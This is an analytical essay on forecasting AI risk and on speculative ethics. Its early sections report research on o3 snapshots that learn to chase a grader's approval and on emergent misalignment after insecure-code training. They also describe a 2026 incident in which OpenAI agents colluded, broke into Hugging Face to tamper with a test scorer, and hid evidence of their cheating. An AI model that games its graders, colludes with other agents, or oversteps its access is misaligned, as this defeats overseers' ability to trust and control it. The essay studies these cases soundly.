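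| Snapshot | Promises broken, believing the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later snapshot was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed these preferences in trivial matters of style, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Their choices between users and developers changed comparatively little. In a different model, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

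These snapshots had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that people used. Late in training, the model broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Most of the gap therefore came from the copy that had learned to expect a reward for honesty and became much more honest. That is good news if a developer can keep a model convinced that honesty is rewarded, but it does not suggest that the model values honesty for its own sake.

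Moving the coin during training worked in CoinRun, but a similar remedy may not work here. An agent that only runs right loses points when the coin is moved, whereas a model that correctly guesses what its grader wants will score well however varied the training is. In this respect, the newer experiment is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues feared. It still does not show a model with a hidden long-term aim, and Højmark and colleagues say their measure cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other purpose.

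Theorists deserve credit for describing the problem before anyone had demonstrated it in a trained agent, but others could have predicted it too. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector, reported in 2018, that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from instead of signs of the disease. Anyone who knew of it had reason to expect that agents would also learn convenient substitutes for what they were meant to learn. The theorists added the idea that a capable system might pursue the substitute competently and might conceal it.

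### Emergent misalignment

Experiments have also produced a finding that hardly anyone expected. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then tested the model with questions on other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Its responses sometimes included claims that AI should enslave people, or dangerous advice for a user who was bored.

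It gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time on eight questions that the team had picked partly because they brought out the effect. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to those questions. The rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, because training in one bad habit had produced bad behaviour in general.

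The comparison conditions are the most informative part of the study. Models trained on the same number of secure examples showed no such effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code alone therefore could not be the cause. The effect seems to depend on what the exchange implies about the assistant. A third group, trained to comply with harmful requests, became more willing to help with them but gave far fewer hostile answers to ordinary questions than the models in the main experiment.

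The version published in Nature in January 2026 extended the work to newer models and reported that the worst affected gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. By then OpenAI researchers had found patterns inside a model that corresponded to something like a villainous character and largely restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples.

The team found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real ones very surprising. This is better evidence of what people had expected than the usual recollections afterwards, since people who have seen a result tend to think they would have predicted it.

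Neither camp forecast this effect. Theories about ideal agents did not address insecure code, and people who worked with language models every day did not foresee the effect either. But experimenters found a clue to the cause by varying the conditions, and other researchers have since used the same idea in a remedy. Training a model to cheat can make it misbehave elsewhere, and telling it during training that the cheating is acceptable reduces this. Højmark and colleagues caution that the remedy is only partial.

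Most of this evidence consists of models' answers to questions. A model that praises tyranny in a chat might not pursue it if it had the means. The finding is more useful as a warning about extrapolation, because a small amount of extra training changed the model's behaviour in areas the training did not cover.

### Whether understanding human values was the hard part

In October 2023 Barnett argued that language models had shown an older warning to be mistaken. Yudkowsky had written in 2007 about a machine that grants wishes literally. When a man asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, it blows up the building and throws her clear. Yudkowsky's moral was that no short instruction captures everything people care about. Barnett replied that GPT-4 could judge such an outcome about as sensibly as an ordinary person. He said that if developers could get a usable judge of outcomes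 simply by training a language model, then specifying human values had proved easier than Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had suggested, and they should become somewhat more optimistic.

Yudkowsky answered that Barnett had misread him. He said he had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and thought the difficulty was making it care. The older texts support him on this. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, titled a 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, and Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an AI might know its programmers had meant something else and still pursue the goal they had given it.

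But Barnett had anticipated this reply. He claimed that some people had expected trouble in obtaining a judge of human values that people could inspect and use before superintelligence arrived, not that anyone had expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of those values. He has a good case for this narrower claim, since talks by Yudkowsky and Soares in 2016 and 2017 dwelt on how hard it would be to write down what people value. But they did not say what a machine would have to do, or by when, to prove them wrong, so each side could read the old texts in its own favour.

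A better objection to Barnett is that judging ordinary cases is much easier than judging reliably when someone is searching for your mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. It would be an excellent adviser to someone with one plan to check. But if a powerful system tried 100,000 harmful plans, and the judge's errors were independent, it would almost certainly find one that the judge approves (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%). Barnett's evidence does not settle whether language models can serve as judges against such a search.

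According to one reader's summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope observed that improvements in AI's abilities had usually combined well with existing alignment methods, and he expected this to continue. That is a fair inference for the next few models, but it is weaker for a system able to deceive its testers, because there is no past record of such systems.

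The o3 experiment is also relevant to this dispute. A grader that understands human values perfectly could still train a model whose real goal is the grader's approval. Barnett was right that it had become easier to build a system that understands human values, but training a model to adopt those values as its own goals is still an unsolved problem.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had found a way to communicate and help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

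The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they joined. The reason agents gave most often was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, passwords, or shared computing resources. Agents tried to hide evidence of cheating, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

In the LessWrong discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one contributor wrote that the agents' behaviour was "already predicted long ago". This claim has some merit, because the agents pursued an ordinary goal, passing a test, by gathering unauthorised information, access and allies, which is roughly what instrumental convergence implies. But the contributor admitted that they had not predicted the details accurately.

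Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. This fits the theory less well, because an agent intent on its own survival would not do that. Bostrom's caveat about software that can copy itself allows for this behavior, but an argument consistent with both self-preservation and self-sacrifice gains less support from observing either.

Other contributors proposed a narrower explanation based on the design of the test. The assigned task was hacking, so the agents were already thinking about it. The investigators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. The agents also had reason to believe that the scorer would fail them for using any other way. They were wrong, but a contributor pointed out that published versions of the test did include such a check. An agent trained to score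 well has a strong incentive to attack the scorer if its task is impossible and it believes an honest failure would score nothing. Nearly all the agents in the attack, and perhaps all, had started on this one test.

This explanation is narrower than instrumental convergence, but it is not reassuring. It closely resembles the cleaning robot that disables its own vision, the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured, and Ring and Orseau's agents that seize their own reward signal. Both the theorists and the experimenters had predicted that AI trained on scores would attack the scoring. The most common motive in July therefore supports that specific prediction better than it supports the general one about power.

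How much the incident should change anyone's mind depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose someone considers two views equally likely, that present agents overstep their authority on most hard tasks, or that they do so only on tests as badly designed as this one. If an incident like July's had a 90% chance of happening under the first view and 60% under the second, it should raise their confidence in the first from 50% to 60%. Similar behaviour in ordinary office work would be stronger evidence. If that had a 50% chance under the first view and 5% under the second, it would raise their confidence in the first to about 91%.

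Some evidence suggests that the behaviour goes beyond this test. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has described similar cases and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. The Anthropic cases it describes also involved agents cheating on tasks, so they show that the problem is widespread but not that it extends beyond scoring. At least one agent in July recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

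The finding about motive is uncertain. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on a belief it never writes down, and that what it writes often doesn't match what it does. The investigators also relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, and its descriptions of the agents' conduct were sometimes too favourable. One version of GPT-5.6 had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI limited the investigation to one week and a set list of questions, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen.

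METR now wants companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious incidents and how training produced those motives, ideally with independent researchers. For July's attack, the obvious experiment would be to give the same model the same test without the impossible tasks and see whether it still targeted the scorer. Nobody can run that experiment now because OpenAI has deactivated the model responsible for most of the activity and closed it to researchers.

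## Whether speculation takes attention from present problems

In *If and Then*, Nordmann argued that ethicists did harm by debating immortality, thought-reading machines and abundance through nanotechnology, even though nobody could yet say whether such things would come. Drexler's critics and METR's forecasters, by contrast, argued about whether a forecast was right.

He gave three reasons. Speculative ethics makes a mere possibility look like a certainty. It directs scarce ethical concern to futures that nobody has good reason to expect. It also raises some questions that make no sense, because the people asking them have no standpoint from which to answer.

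### Where the "if" disappears

Nordmann calls making a possibility look certain "foreshortening the conditional", and his clearest example concerns research on ageing. He gives lines 1 and 4 below, the first a statement he accepts and the second the version it turns into. Lines 2 and 3 fill in the steps between them.

1. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder.
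2. Withholding the treatment would amount to murder.
3. Anyone who opposes research on the treatment is withholding it.
4. Anyone who doubts that the research will succeed soon enough is complicit in murder.

Line 1 commits nobody to anything today, because it is only about a question that would arise if the treatment existed. An ethicist may be able to defend the answer in line 2, but it too applies only if the treatment exists. Line 3 drops the "if", although a doctor cannot withhold a drug that nobody has invented. Line 4 then extends the charge from opposing the research to doubting it, which would make a scientist an accomplice for giving an honest opinion about the odds.

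One can repair the argument by saying that the research has some chance of success and that support would improve that chance. That may well create a duty to help, as it does with cancer research. But the strength of the duty depends on the size of the chance, which line 4 leaves out. Nordmann also doesn't show that anyone has asserted line 4. He quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research on ageing, who sees no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing. De Grey's remark is close to line 2, and he accuses nobody of murder in it.

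Nordmann contrasts this with the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. That claim is far more alarming than scientists' projections. He says people responded to such statements by looking to the present and the past for evidence of whether the trend would continue and whether anyone could stop it. They didn't call for an ethics of life in a flooded world. The contrast is less sharp now, because governments have begun to plan for places they may lose. Under a treaty signed in 2023, Australia accepts a limited number of migrants each year from Tuvalu, a low-lying island state. But scientists had first spent decades establishing that the seas were rising, so the example still supports Nordmann's preference for examining a trend before considering the ethics of its consequences.

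A forecast based on a trend can also depend on an unstated "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, which let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. Patients managed 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Speech runs at roughly 7,000 bits per minute, at eight bits per letter. "A similar rate" could mean two things, and the 2020 date follows from neither. Multiplying the speed by 20 every four years would match speech in about 2013, while adding 38 bits per minute every four years would take more than 700 years.

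Nordmann doubted that any existing trend led from spelling words by concentrating to communicating thoughts. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University turned a paralysed woman's attempted speech into text at 62 words per minute, about 40% of normal speaking speed. The workshop's forecast date was too early, but not absurdly so. Nordmann was right that this would not be mind-reading, since the system detected the woman's attempts to move her mouth and tongue.

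### Scarce concern and missing standpoints

When Nordmann says that ethical concern is scarce, he means that ethicists who discuss distant technologies overlook duller ones that already affect people. While they debated machines that would read thoughts, surgeons were putting electrodes into patients' brains to treat tremors and severe depression. Switching on one of these deep-brain stimulators can immediately change a person's mood. He also thinks that molecular manufacturing drew attention away from new materials, even though few twentieth-century inventions mattered more than plastics. He gives no figures for how ethicists spent their time.

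Nordmann's argument about intelligibility is aimed at plans to remake human beings. Judging such a future requires a standard, but there is no fixed human nature to use as one, because people have always changed along with their tools, and the forecast implies that present values will no longer apply. People could impose those values on their descendants anyway, which Nordmann calls paternalism, or leave every choice to the descendants, which means giving up on judgement. He adds that nobody can say what would make humanity as a whole better, and asks whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings would start beating one another up. He says enthusiasts avoid the difficulty by splitting a person into separate functions and asking for more of each.

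This is a problem for claims that radically altered people would live better lives, but it hardly affects the forecasts about AI and molecular factories. People understand losing a job, living under a tyrant or being killed, so they can judge a technology that caused any of these without imagining a new kind of human being. The charge of paternalism is also overstated, since parents and governments constantly make choices for people they cannot consult.

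Nordmann accepts thought experiments but objects when philosophers present them as foresight. Philosophers can learn something about what people value, for example, by asking whether someone free to choose a body and mind would choose roughly the ones they have.

### Roache's reply

In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache answered the complaint that speculation uses up scarce concern. She argued that a rule against speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important projects in ethics. Ethicists should work on whatever matters most, she said, whether or not it is speculative. She pointed out that cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a highly unlikely outcome if it is bad enough. John Weckert and James Moor, writing on nanotechnology, had wanted precautions only against "credible" threats. Roache noted that their rule would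 ignore some risks that cost-benefit analysis counts.

She assumed that attention is limited and disputed only how to ration it. She set aside Nordmann's other two arguments, saying they did not make a compelling case against speculation by themselves. She thought the problem of unintelligible questions arguably did not exist but had no space to explain why, so that argument is still unanswered.

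Roache's decision to leave out foreshortening matters more. Anyone who weighs harms by their likelihood, as she recommends, needs a fair estimate of that likelihood. If speculative writing makes a 1-in-1,000 possibility feel like 1 in 10, people who use her method will give it about 100 times too much weight. Her reply therefore doesn't answer Nordmann's strongest argument, and she has reason to accept it. The argument allows people to speculate as long as they keep the "if" and estimate its odds where they can.

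### Checking the promises

In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of technology policy, argued that raising irrelevant concerns takes time from more valuable work. They were replying to the editors of a book on nanoethics, who had suggested that raising an irrelevant concern is better than being unprepared. For example, ethicists worried that new medical tests would reveal diseases nobody could treat. Nordmann and Rip asked whether the tests would reveal diseases at all, since more data about a patient are of little use until somebody connects them to an illness. Meanwhile, few ethicists had written about remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals.

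Nordmann and Rip's own account of the field gives reason to doubt that the amount of attention to ethics is fixed. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto complained that hardly anyone was publishing on the ethics of nanotechnology. Six years later the subject had a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Speculation may have contributed to this growth by attracting philosophers who would not have been interested in antibacterial coatings. Nordmann and Rip saw a less healthy cause, arguing that the people promoting grand visions were the first to ask for ethical debate because it made those visions seem more credible. The New Atlantis also saw little promise in ethical debate that came before the technology, because bioethics had begun with medical practices that were already in use.

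Some critics of speculation thought it premature to discuss the privacy of brain activity, but legislatures have since taken up the subject. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. These laws cover measurements of the nervous system rather than readable thoughts, and nobody has shown that the early debates influenced them. Still, the subject turned out to deserve some attention, and a ban on speculation would have prevented that.

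Nordmann and Rip wanted ethicists to examine the quality of promises, because few people had any incentive to do so. They did not ask for a ban on speculation. Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, had already proposed a way to examine promises, called "vision assessment", which Nordmann recommended in 2007. Grunwald argues that ethics depends on assumptions about the future, so ethicists have to ask how well founded those assumptions are. People's vision of a technology can influence what governments fund before the technology exists. An assessor can already ask which parts of that vision rest on established knowledge, which are guesses, and what problem the technology is supposed to solve.

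For Drexler's factory, an assessor would separate the textbook physics from the untested reactions, and both from the claims about an arms race. The National Research Council did the technical part of this in 2006. Grunwald later suggested calling the more remote discussions explorative philosophy instead of speculative ethics, which at least makes it clear that they don't offer instructions. His approach deals well with false certainty but does less about scarce attention, because a thorough assessment also takes time and somebody has to decide which visions deserve one.

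### Speculation in bioethics

Later writers have argued that speculation can help with present problems. Diane Michelfelder's *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011) draws on the history of environmental ethics and suggests that speculation can bring out values and questions people would otherwise miss.

Johnson and Romanis (2023) give more detailed examples in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*. No machine can yet replace pregnancy, but writers who imagined an artificial placenta in today's hospitals saw how people might use it to coerce pregnant patients, because doctors often treat the interests of patient and fetus as opposed. One of these writers imagined white women choosing the device freely while Black women were forced to use it. Imagining the machine makes an existing inequality easier to see, so the same work can address both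 future technology and present problems. Johnson and Romanis do not compare its value for present problems with that of spending the same time studying real maternity wards.

They also say that speculation can prepare people for later decisions. One of their examples is Moral Machine, a website where the public chose whom a self-driving car should hit if it had to hit somebody. Companies now run driverless taxis, so we can compare that preparation with real events. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. California's regulator suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The important questions were whether the car could detect a person and whether the company was honest, and Moral Machine covered neither.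 This was one accident, but it shows the kind of mismatch that Nordmann feared.

Johnson and Romanis attach conditions to their defence, saying that researchers should make clear what is and isn't possible now and should not assume that somebody ought to develop the technology. They admit that bioethicists often overstate what a technology can do, because the pressure to publish encourages them to make every issue sound urgent. Maslen takes a similar position in *Speculating about technology in ethics*. She thinks ethical analysis is most useful in advance, but that even scientists have limited knowledge of an emerging technology.

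### What three survey experiments measured

The complaint that speculation takes attention from present problems became prominent in debates about AI after the release of ChatGPT. In 2023 an editorial in Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Huw Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies, much as Roache had, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Neither side had much evidence about whether discussion of future risks displaced discussion of present ones.

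Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

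Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected *p*-value |
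|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

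If existential headlines distracted people, their ratings of immediate harms should fall. This happened only in the second study, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and the larger third study did not repeat it. The third study's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which allows for only a small fall. Still, the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. It may have mattered that half the second study's participants were British, or that each person rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them.

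In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not stop people from worrying about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. They also predate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and readers may now respond differently to a headline about AI escaping control.

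A bigger limitation is that people rating their worry don't have to choose between the two kinds of harm. They can give both a 10, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both, and a parliamentary committee can't use the same hour for hearings on both. Nordmann was writing about ethicists' working time, which is also limited. The experiments refute a claim about public opinion that many critics of AI "doomsday" talk had made, but they don't test Nordmann's claim.

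### Laws, grants and research papers

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered whether talk of extinction distracts politicians and companies from present harms. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) Critics say that such talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, and turns companies and legislators towards future systems. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it had happened, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the funding and the alarm.

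They found little sign that legislators had neglected present problems. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. In autumn 2025 he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risks and, two weeks later, one on companion chatbots.

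These examples show that politicians can deal with both, but not how much they would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. The dispute is about that comparison, which nobody can observe directly. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might be a priority for one side and useless to the other.

Distraction is easiest to see when an agenda has a fixed length. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential danger, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. This division is reasonable if those processes are working, but at the summit itself existential danger clearly took time from present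 harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later said fears of an apocalypse were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

Grants provide a little evidence that speculation about AI's future doesn't take attention from its present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the risk of human extinction from AI had been in the news for months, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But interest in AI in general was growing, so these sums might have been larger without competition from speculative concerns.

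The largest count of papers bearing on expert attention is in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords and a language model, they classed 2,874 as AI safety, 2,959 as AI ethics and 609 as a mixture. In their network of co-authors, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. They describe this as a schism, though they also found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

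Safety and ethics were almost equal in size, so safety had not crowded ethics out of these conferences. "Safety" is also much broader than speculation about superintelligence, since it includes work on making present systems harder to attack. The two fields together made up only about 6% of the papers, so researchers who took up safety could have come from the other 94% instead of from ethics. Nobody can tell from co-authorship which happened. To find out, someone would have to follow individual researchers, or a fixed budget, for several years and record what work catastrophic risk replaced.

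## How early to prepare for a technology that may not come

People who agree that a forecast deserves attention can still disagree about when to act on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why the timing is difficult in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, explains that this happens because people and institutions adjust to the technology, and some of them acquire an interest in keeping it.

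Collingridge assumed that some decisions would turn out to be wrong, so he recommended choosing ones that are quick and cheap to correct, rather than concluding that people need better forecasts. For example, a country with many small power stations can change course more easily than one with a few enormous ones, though it gives up some economies of scale. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, many scholars cite his dilemma without discussing his remedies.

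He also noticed that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Energy planners who expected demand to grow built extra capacity to be safe, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand grew.

Later critics mainly object that Collingridge separated technology from society too neatly, as if engineers first made a thing and society then tried to control it. Critics such as Kiran prefer to intervene during development, when engineers and outsiders can still work out together what a technology is for. Collingridge had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". That answers the complaint that he ignored society, but the critics are right that development has a middle period when people know something about the technology and can still change some of it.

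Leaded petrol shows why this matters. American companies began selling it in 1923, and at a government conference in 1925 public-health experts warned that it could poison people, so ignorance was less of an obstacle than the dilemma suggests. Control was also still fairly easy, because refiners and car makers had not yet built much around leaded petrol. But the United States did not finish removing lead from fuel for road vehicles until 1996. Genus and Stirling mention one reason, which Collingridge had noted: a single scientist, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on lead, and his findings led to an incorrect limit for safe exposure.

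Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, says people often wrongly treat the dilemma as a problem to overcome. He quotes the usual advice to intervene "early enough to be constructive but late enough to be meaningful". The advice is sensible, but it doesn't help anyone recognise the right moment.

### A rule for deciding

Some preparation takes years however much money is available, so waiting can leave too little time for it. Waiting can also let a bad design become entrenched, as leaded petrol did. People who decide to wait may miss the warning they are waiting for, especially if nobody has the job of looking for it.

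Starting early wastes effort if the technology never comes. It can also produce rules that don't suit the technology that does come. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required somebody to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the law held back light motor cars until 1896. Such delays matter because failing to innovate can be irresponsible too, which *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, a post on Jones's blog, points out. A plan can also create false confidence. Urueña discusses Nordmann's warning that talk about the future may produce an illusion of control over it.

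A simple rule puts some of these costs together:

prepare now if *p* × *q* × *r* × *L* > cost

*p* is the chance that the technology arrives, and *q* is the chance that, if it does, the warning comes too late to prepare. *L* is the loss, and *r* is the share of it that preparation would prevent. The rule includes *q* because preparing now gains nothing if people would have time to do the same thing later.

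Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of arriving and would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Preparation costs 1 unit and would prevent a tenth of the loss. If there is a 30% chance that the warning comes too late, preparing now is worth more than it costs:

0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.5

If that chance is only 10%, the result is 0.5, and waiting is better. The break-even point is 20%. Two people could agree about the technology, the damage and the remedy but disagree about what to do because one expects better warning. The specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed about molecular manufacturing thought *q* was low, unless a government ran a secret programme. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect put *q* close to 1 for superintelligence, since they think the first decisive evidence could be the disaster itself.

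The rule compares only preparing now with waiting. A third choice is to wait but pay somebody to monitor the field. Suppose spending 0.1 units on monitoring would cut the chance of a late warning from 30% to 15%. The table compares each choice with waiting without monitoring. It ignores the expected cost of preparing later, which is small here because the technology probably won't arrive.

| Choice | Cost | Expected loss prevented | Net gain |
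|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Monitor, and prepare if warned | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Do both | 1.1 | 1.50 | 0.40 |

Monitoring is a better choice than preparing now in this example, even though preparing now passed the original test. Monitoring would be the worse choice if *q* were higher or if the danger gave no sign before it struck.

The rule also leaves out harm done by the preparation. If early regulations had a 10% chance of blocking something worth 6 units, the expected harm of 0.6 would exceed the net gain of 0.5 from preparing now. The rule also omits other uses for the money, as well as who pays and who benefits. And it treats *p* and *L* as fixed, although people's decisions can change both. Amodei (2026) makes this last objection about AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks it is a mistake to think of building AI as rolling dice with a fixed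 chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

The more serious problem is that somebody has to supply *p* and *L*. Because the rule multiplies them, a large enough *L* can justify almost any precaution, however small *p* is. In 2012 Szabo called movements that rely on this reasoning "Pascal's scams", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. *Probability* (2013), a blog post that reprints part of Szabo's essay, includes his example of a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion. Naively multiplying the two makes the chance worth up to $1 million of effort. But unlike a lottery's known odds, the low probability in a speculative forecast usually reflects a lack of evidence.

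Szabo's first objection was that, with such poor evidence, people usually can't tell a 1-in-1,000 chance from a 1-in-a-billion chance. He also argued that people who know so little can easily overlook some consequences, so their precautions might make things worse. And he complained that believers often cannot name an affordable experiment that would lower their estimate, much like his 2007 complaint about untestable designs.

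The first objection is weaker than it looks. If the true odds are equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, the average is about 1 in 2,000, so the expected loss is still half what it would be at 1 in 1,000. Szabo gets a much smaller figure only if, as he also claims, imagination and bias tend to make such estimates too high. If 999 out of 1,000 forecasts of this kind deserve odds of 1 in a billion and the other deserves 1 in 1,000, the average falls to about 1 in a million. Nordmann's complaint that speculation makes remote possibilities feel certain supports Szabo's claim about bias.

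One reply is that the forecasts Szabo had in mind do not depend on tiny probabilities. In *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a contributor said that staff at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had explicitly rejected reasoning from tiny probabilities and argued that the risks were quite probable. Another contributor answered that the institute's work also had to have a reasonable chance of averting those risks. A donor should ask about both probabilities, because a high probability of the risk (*p*) does not justify a project whose chance of averting it (*r*) is one in a billion.

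*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives a different reply, which is that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or try to prevent them. An American who drives about 80 miles runs roughly that risk of dying in a crash, and most wear a seat belt. A small probability is therefore not a reason to do nothing. Decades of accident records support the figure for driving, but no such records exist for molecular factories or superintelligence, so Szabo's complaint about invented numbers still applies. A forecaster can at least give a range. In the example above, reducing *p* from 5% to 0.05% cuts the value of preparing from 1.5 to 0.015. Anyone who then makes *L* a hundred times larger to restore the original answer is doing what Szabo warned about.

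### Szilard, Asilomar and nanoparticles

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London, and soon afterwards thought of a chain reaction, in which an atom split or transformed by a neutron releases more neutrons, which do the same to other atoms. He did not know which element would work, but he applied for a patent in 1934 and in 1936 persuaded the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938, after years of failed experiments, he wrote to the Admiralty that it could drop the patent. German chemists were then discovering that uranium splits, and a month later he asked the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

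Szilard then tried to stop other physicists from publishing. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means people may die of it. The Americans were willing to delay publication, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its neutron measurements in spring 1939, and that April German physicists alerted their government to the military possibilities of a chain reaction. Physicists in the United States began systematically withholding such papers in 1940.

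Szilard had little to lose from secrecy, so the rule would have supported it even with a low *p*. The problem was *r*, because a single group's refusal could defeat the whole effort. If each of five groups had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. Szilard was right about the physics years before most of his colleagues, but this did not let him control it.

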